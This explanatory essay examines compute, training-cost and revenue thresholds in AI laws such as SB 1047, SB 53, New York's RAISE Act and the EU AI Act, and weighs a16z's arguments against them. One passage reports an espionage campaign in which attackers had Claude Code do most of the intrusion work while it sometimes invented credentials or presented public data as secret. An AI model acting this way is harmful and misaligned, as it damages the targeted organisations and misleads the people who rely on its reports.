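Appenzeller found the idea that AI might take over the world "kind of funny." He said anyone who uses the models knows that they make constant mistakes, get stuck and need supervision. He thought they could perhaps work alone for "a couple of minutes or a couple of hours" on very simple tasks, which put them "light years away" from acting independently.

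The other danger was that a model might help someone make a biological weapon. Appenzeller argued that models "can't really innovate." Borrowing the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's comparison of models to ghosts, he described them as echoes of the past that play human data back to us. He said that if a model can answer a question clearly, the answer is typically somewhere on the internet, where a Google search would find it.

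His estimate of how long models could work was roughly fair when he made it. METR, which tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon," the length of the tasks it completes half the time, based on how long they would take a skilled person. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR found that the longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and had doubled about every seven months since 2019. This doesn't mean that an office could leave such a model alone for an hour, because it fails half of such tasks, most of them involve software, and they all have answers that METR can check. Nor does the ability to do long tasks give a model any reason to seize power. But "light years" was a poor guess, because at that rate an hour becomes a working day in less than two years.

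Appenzeller's claim that models can't innovate is weaker. In May 2025, months before he made it, Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose programs and a computer tests them and keeps the best. *AlphaEvolve* (Google DeepMind, 2025) reports that the system found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best previous method of its kind, known since 1969, needed 49, so no web search could have found the new one. Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check each attempt, whereas someone designing a pathogen has to grow and test it in a laboratory. The result is therefore little direct evidence about biological weapons, but it contradicts Appenzeller's general reason for dismissing them, which was that a model can't produce anything new.

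His point about web search was weak even without new discoveries. A beginner may fail at a dangerous procedure even when every step is public, because they don't know which sources to trust or why an attempt has failed. A model that can answer follow-up questions provides help that a list of search results doesn't.

The most direct evidence concerns cyberattacks, one of the harms that SB 1047 named. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes an operation that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about thirty organizations and broke into a few. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping in for only a handful of decisions in each attack.

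Parts of the case fit Appenzeller's description. The attackers relied mostly on existing hacking tools, and Claude sometimes made up login details or presented public information as secret, so someone had to check its results. Still, Claude carried out most of a long, complex operation, and it was dangerous without inventing anything new.

The attack also makes his argument about foreign models more uncomfortable. Anthropic keeps Claude's weights private, so it could close the attackers' accounts once it noticed them. Nobody can cut off a group running an equally capable open model on its own machines, and a California law won't stop a developer in China from publishing one.

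## The case against compute and training-cost thresholds

In their 2025 essay, Appenzeller and Perault argue that a threshold on development can't separate startups from large companies, because both are trying to build good models. They contrast AI with construction, where an expensive building almost always comes from a large developer, whereas a handful of people with enough money from investors can build an expensive AI model.

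### Why fixed numbers age

In his autumn 2025 conversation with Perault for a16z, Appenzeller called any fixed number in a law "just a time bomb," because chips keep getting faster. He said that Intel's first processor performed about 100,000 operations per second and that Nvidia's H100 performs about four quadrillion, a gain he put at roughly 10 million times. The gain is actually 40 billion times (4 × 10^15 ÷ 10^5 = 4 × 10^10). He also said that AI chips had become 1,000 times faster in the past ten years. He expected that a single chip would eventually be able to train a model above the threshold, and that the law would then cover hobbyists.

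One H100 would need nearly 800 years to perform 10^26 operations at that speed. If chips become 1,000 times faster over the next decade, as they did over the last, the hobbyist would still have to run a top data center chip at full speed for about ten months.

That is an optimistic estimate, because four quadrillion is a theoretical peak for low-precision arithmetic. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the European Commission, put the H100's peak at about one quadrillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers, the usual format for training. They add that chips typically reach only 20 to 60 percent of their peak when training language models. Appenzeller's figure appears to be for 8-bit numbers, which double the speed, with a shortcut for skipping zeros that doubles it again. At 40 percent of the 16-bit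 peak, training would take nearly eight years instead of ten months. Some of the past thousandfold gain probably came from switching to less precise numbers, and chip designers can't keep lowering precision forever.

Falling prices are a better reason to worry about fixed thresholds. In 2024 Heim and Koessler estimated that 10^26 operations cost about $70 million, and that the computing a dollar buys doubles about every 2.1 years. At that rate the same training run would cost about $2.6 million ten years later, which plenty of startups could afford, though few hobbyists could. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that by the end of 2028, 103 to 306 models would exceed 10^25 operations and 45 to 148 would exceed 10^26. In April 2025 about 30 publicly available models exceeded the lower threshold and two exceeded the higher one.

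The essay's example of an outdated threshold is less convincing. In 2023 the campaign group PauseAI proposed requiring government approval for any model with more than a billion weights, which Appenzeller and Perault say might have seemed high at the time. But GPT-3 already had 175 billion weights in 2020. PauseAI's threshold was low from the start, so it is poor evidence of how quickly a well-chosen one would become outdated.

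Regulators can update an outdated threshold, though perhaps not quickly enough. The EU's AI Act tells the European Commission to amend its threshold when technology makes that necessary. California's SB 53 requires a state department to recommend changes every year from January 2027. Perault thinks lawmaking will always lag behind the technology, which is a fair objection to California's arrangement because the legislature has to act on the department's recommendations. The Commission can change its threshold without a new law, but it may still be slow. In 2025, when the Act's duties for models above the threshold took effect, Erben and colleagues were already recommending an increase from 10^25 to 10^26, with a review twice a year. They thought the lower number would capture too many models, including older ones that probably posed no systemic risk.

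It also isn't obvious whether regulators should raise or lower the threshold over time. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research suggesting that better algorithms are worth a doubling of training compute every nine months. At that rate, after three years a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations by using about 6 × 10^24. Regulators would have to lower the threshold to keep covering models of that ability, which would bring in many more small companies, or raise it to spare those companies, which would exempt the models.

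Kumar and Manning also looked at a threshold that rises with the largest training run so far, covering any model within a factor of ten of it. It would capture a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. That would suit a regulator who mainly wants to examine new abilities as they first appear. However, developers would need to know the size of the largest run, which companies often keep secret.

Even a perfectly updated threshold wouldn't satisfy Appenzeller and Perault, because they want startups to compete at the frontier. Appenzeller said that a couple of PhD students can sometimes raise more than $100 million, enough to train what some people would call a frontier model. A threshold that covers all frontier models would also cover models from startups like these.

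### Who pays for a model built from other models

The essay's second argument is that nobody can say what many models cost. If Developer A spends $10 million fine-tuning a model that Developer B spent $40 million pre-training, A's model cost either $10 million or $50 million, depending on whether B's spending counts. If B's spending counts, a startup could acquire legal duties by downloading an open model, even though open models are supposed to help startups.

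SB 1047 addressed this with separate thresholds for original and fine-tuned models, which would have exempted both developers. B's $40 million was well under the $100 million minimum, and at Heim and Koessler's prices, A's $10 million would buy only about half the computing needed to trigger the duties for fine-tuning. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 take a similar approach. A company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes responsible for it as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the cutoff is a third of the relevant legal threshold.

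Appenzeller and Perault give the example of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train its V3 model to write out its reasoning, selected about a million of the resulting texts, and fine-tuned Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama model on them. Appenzeller and Perault estimate that the final training run cost less than $1,000, the research behind the texts cost millions, and all of Meta's and DeepSeek's related research and development cost close to $1 billion.

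The lowest figure is about right if the texts were short. The formula in a16z's cost guide puts training on a million texts of a thousand tokens each at 4.2 × 10^20 operations, or roughly $500 on rented H100s. Written-out reasoning is often several thousand tokens long, so the run may well have cost a few thousand dollars. The gap between the lowest and highest estimates is still enormous, but a law can specify which costs count, and SB 1047 counted the computing used for training. The essay also estimates that as much as 90 percent of the cost of developing a model comes before the final run, in experiments, data and failed attempts, and concludes that many models would exceed a $100 million threshold. That conclusion holds only if the law counts research as well as training.

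New York's RAISE Act, as Governor Kathy Hochul first signed it, covered a distilled model if the computing cost more than $5 million, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. DeepSeek's model would have been far below that threshold. The law counted a company as a large developer once it had spent more than $100 million in total on computing for frontier models.

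Appenzeller and Perault had better objections to this running total. Perault pointed out that such totals often have no time limit, so a company that keeps training will eventually cross the threshold. Appenzeller said that some startups had spent $100 million within their first 12 months, and asked what would happen if two companies merged after each had spent $55 million. New York counted only spending on frontier models, so most startups would never have reached the threshold. But a company that did could never get back below it, however small it became.

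Counting operations instead of dollars raises some of the same questions. Appenzeller asked how a startup is supposed to know how much training went into a model it has downloaded. Outsiders can often estimate this from the number of weights and training tokens, though some developers don't publish the number of tokens. Erben and colleagues compared two standard methods and found that the results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. That difference matters little when the main legal thresholds are ten times apart, but it matters more to a startup whose model is close to a threshold.

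California's SB 53 largely avoids the problem. It defines a frontier developer by the computing power that "the person has used" to train the model (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). On the most natural reading, a startup that fine-tunes an open model counts only the computing power it used itself.

It is still hard to decide what to count in some cases. Erben and colleagues propose counting a base model's training only once when a developer merges two models built on it. They would leave out failed experiments and any synthetic data that other developers could reuse, such as DeepSeek's million texts. But the AI Act's introductory text lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count. Erben and colleagues also warn that each definition gives developers a reason to find designs that comply on paper but defeat its purpose. Appenzeller expects most of this avoidance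 to come from large companies. They could have a company abroad train a model, take it back as an open model, and say they don't know how much computing went into it. However, SB 53 also covers anyone who "initiated the training," which probably includes a company that orders a model from someone else.

### Whether larger models are more dangerous

Perault asked Appenzeller whether compute and cost thresholds would pick out the most dangerous models, assuming that AI does pose serious safety risks. Appenzeller found it hard to see a connection between size and risk. He said a developer who wants a model that knows about rockets can fine-tune a fairly small model on that one subject and get good results.

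Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) makes this case in more detail. Cohere develops AI models, so it also has a stake in the rules. It argues that a model's ability depends on the quality of its data and on later improvements as well as on training compute, and that its risks depend on where people use it. For example, a model that searches historical records is less dangerous than a similar one that summarizes hospital patients' notes. Cohere also gives examples of small models that outperform much larger ones, such as Llama 3 8B, which outperforms Falcon 180B. But these examples compare models by their number of weights, and training a small model can take a lot of compute if its developer uses enough text.

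Erben and colleagues provide better evidence for Appenzeller's position. They describe a model with 1.3 billion weights whose score on school mathematics problems rose from 45 to 68 percent after extra training that used about 2 percent of the original compute. They also report that DeepSeek used about 20 percent of the compute for its R1 model on training after pre-training, and that this improved the model's reasoning far more than that share would suggest. Small models still seem worse at reasoning across many subjects, but someone who wants to do harm may only need a model that reasons well about one subject.

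Heim and Koessler accept much of this criticism. With more compute, a model makes fewer errors in predicting text, which usually means more ability, and more ability usually means more risk. Each of these relationships is imprecise, so they call compute "a very crude proxy" for risk. They defend it only as a first filter, since testing a model's abilities directly takes much more effort. Under their proposal, a developer whose model crosses the threshold must notify the regulator and test the model, and the safeguards it needs depend on the results. The AI Act works roughly this way, and lets a company argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk.

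Cohere's criticism is much weaker against a threshold used as a filter than against one used as a final judgment of risk. Appenzeller objects even to a filter because it would create work for small companies. Transformer replies that without a filter, regulators would have to demand expensive tests of every new model, which would be worse for startups. It also expects new dangerous abilities to appear first in the models that use the most compute. A threshold can help spot those abilities early even if smaller models acquire them later.

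Appenzeller's objection is strongest for specialized models. President Biden's executive order set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousand times lower than its general one. Heim and Koessler weren't sure that the lower threshold made sense. Specialized biology tools need about a hundred times less compute than general models, so a low threshold would cover a great many developers, and data quality matters more for these tools. A revenue threshold would work no better, because a laboratory with a dangerous biology model may not sell anything.

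### Revenue as the alternative

Appenzeller and Perault prefer a revenue threshold because a company with substantial sales has a product on the market and can pay for lawyers and auditors. It is Perault's second choice, after laws against harmful use that apply to companies of every size. He said the most common response to the essay was to ask why anyone should exempt startups from bad laws instead of passing good ones, and he thought the question was fair.

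Revenue shows how much customers pay a company, not what they do with its models, so the essay is wrong to claim that a revenue threshold focuses on how companies use AI. Most of Google's revenue, for example, comes from advertising. Revenue is a good measure of whether a company can afford to comply with a law, which is the essay's better argument for using it.

The essay doesn't recommend a specific revenue threshold. It rejects a Colorado proposal for a $5 million threshold because that would cover many startups, and is more favorable to a Texas proposal of $100 billion and to the $550 billion cutoff in the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, a federal competition bill. But a company could meet that bill's cutoff through either its annual U.S. sales or its market value, so it wasn't purely a revenue threshold. Companies such as Alphabet, Google's parent, met it through their market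 value.

A $550 billion revenue threshold would exempt Alphabet, which took in about $400 billion in 2025, as well as Microsoft and Meta. A $100 billion threshold would cover all three, but on 2025 revenue it would exempt two of the companies that a law on frontier models is most obviously meant to cover: OpenAI, which took in roughly $13 billion, and Anthropic, which took in less.

In the conversation, Appenzeller suggested that most companies have lawyers and proper accounting by the time they reach about half a billion dollars in revenue. SB 53 uses the same figure. He mentioned one exception, a company with tens of employees that reached $500 million in annualized revenue after selling its product for about 15 months. a16z says this would put the company in the same category as Google under California's law.

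That is wrong for two reasons. SB 53's heavier duties apply only to a company that has also trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and the law counts revenue from the previous calendar year. An annual rate of $500 million means sales of about $42 million in the latest month. If sales had grown steadily from zero, the company's total revenue over its first 15 months would have been only about $330 million. It might well cross the revenue threshold a year later, but by then it could afford a lawyer. Perault acknowledged that policymakers would say this.

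Revenue thresholds also become outdated, as Appenzeller admitted, but much more slowly. At 3 percent annual inflation, $500 million in ten years would be worth about $370 million in today's money.

A more serious problem is that a law based only on revenue would place no duties on a lab with a lot of money and no sales, however capable its models became. Safe Superintelligence, in which a16z has invested, raised $1 billion in 2024 before it had a product. Transformer makes the related point that regulators can measure many other alternatives to compute, such as the number of users, only after a model's release, when it may be too late to prevent harm.

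### What lawmakers chose

California's SB 53 combines a compute threshold with a revenue threshold. Any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish basic information about it on release, report serious safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer that also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year must publish a safety framework and follow it. It must also assess catastrophic risks, including those from using its models internally, and regularly send the state summaries of its assessments of the risks from internal use.

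This spares a startup at the frontier most of the paperwork that worries Appenzeller, but not all of it. The same lighter requirements apply to a rich lab with no revenue. If it never released its model, it would have to report serious incidents but wouldn't have to publish a safety framework. The legislature seems to have seen the risk, because it wrote in the law's findings that smaller companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

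New York adopted a spending threshold and then dropped it. When Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, she complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity," according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* explains that the amendments she signed in March 2026 replaced the old test for large developers with California's threshold of $500 million in revenue. The law still covers only models above 10^26 operations, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* notes, and takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

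The EU's 10^25 threshold has no revenue condition, so a startup can have the same duties as Google. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, based on factors such as how many businesses use it.

Members of both parties in Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. It would set duties, including independent audits and incident reports, according to the developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Saxena reported in September that none of the AI bills approved by House committees that summer had reached the House floor (*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

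The argument over the right threshold continued in October 2026, when the investor David Sacks attacked another draft bill, which he said Anthropic had written, for treating models trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier models. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his prediction that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that 10^25 operations cost only about $7 million, so his worry is reasonable unless the bill also exempts companies with little revenue.
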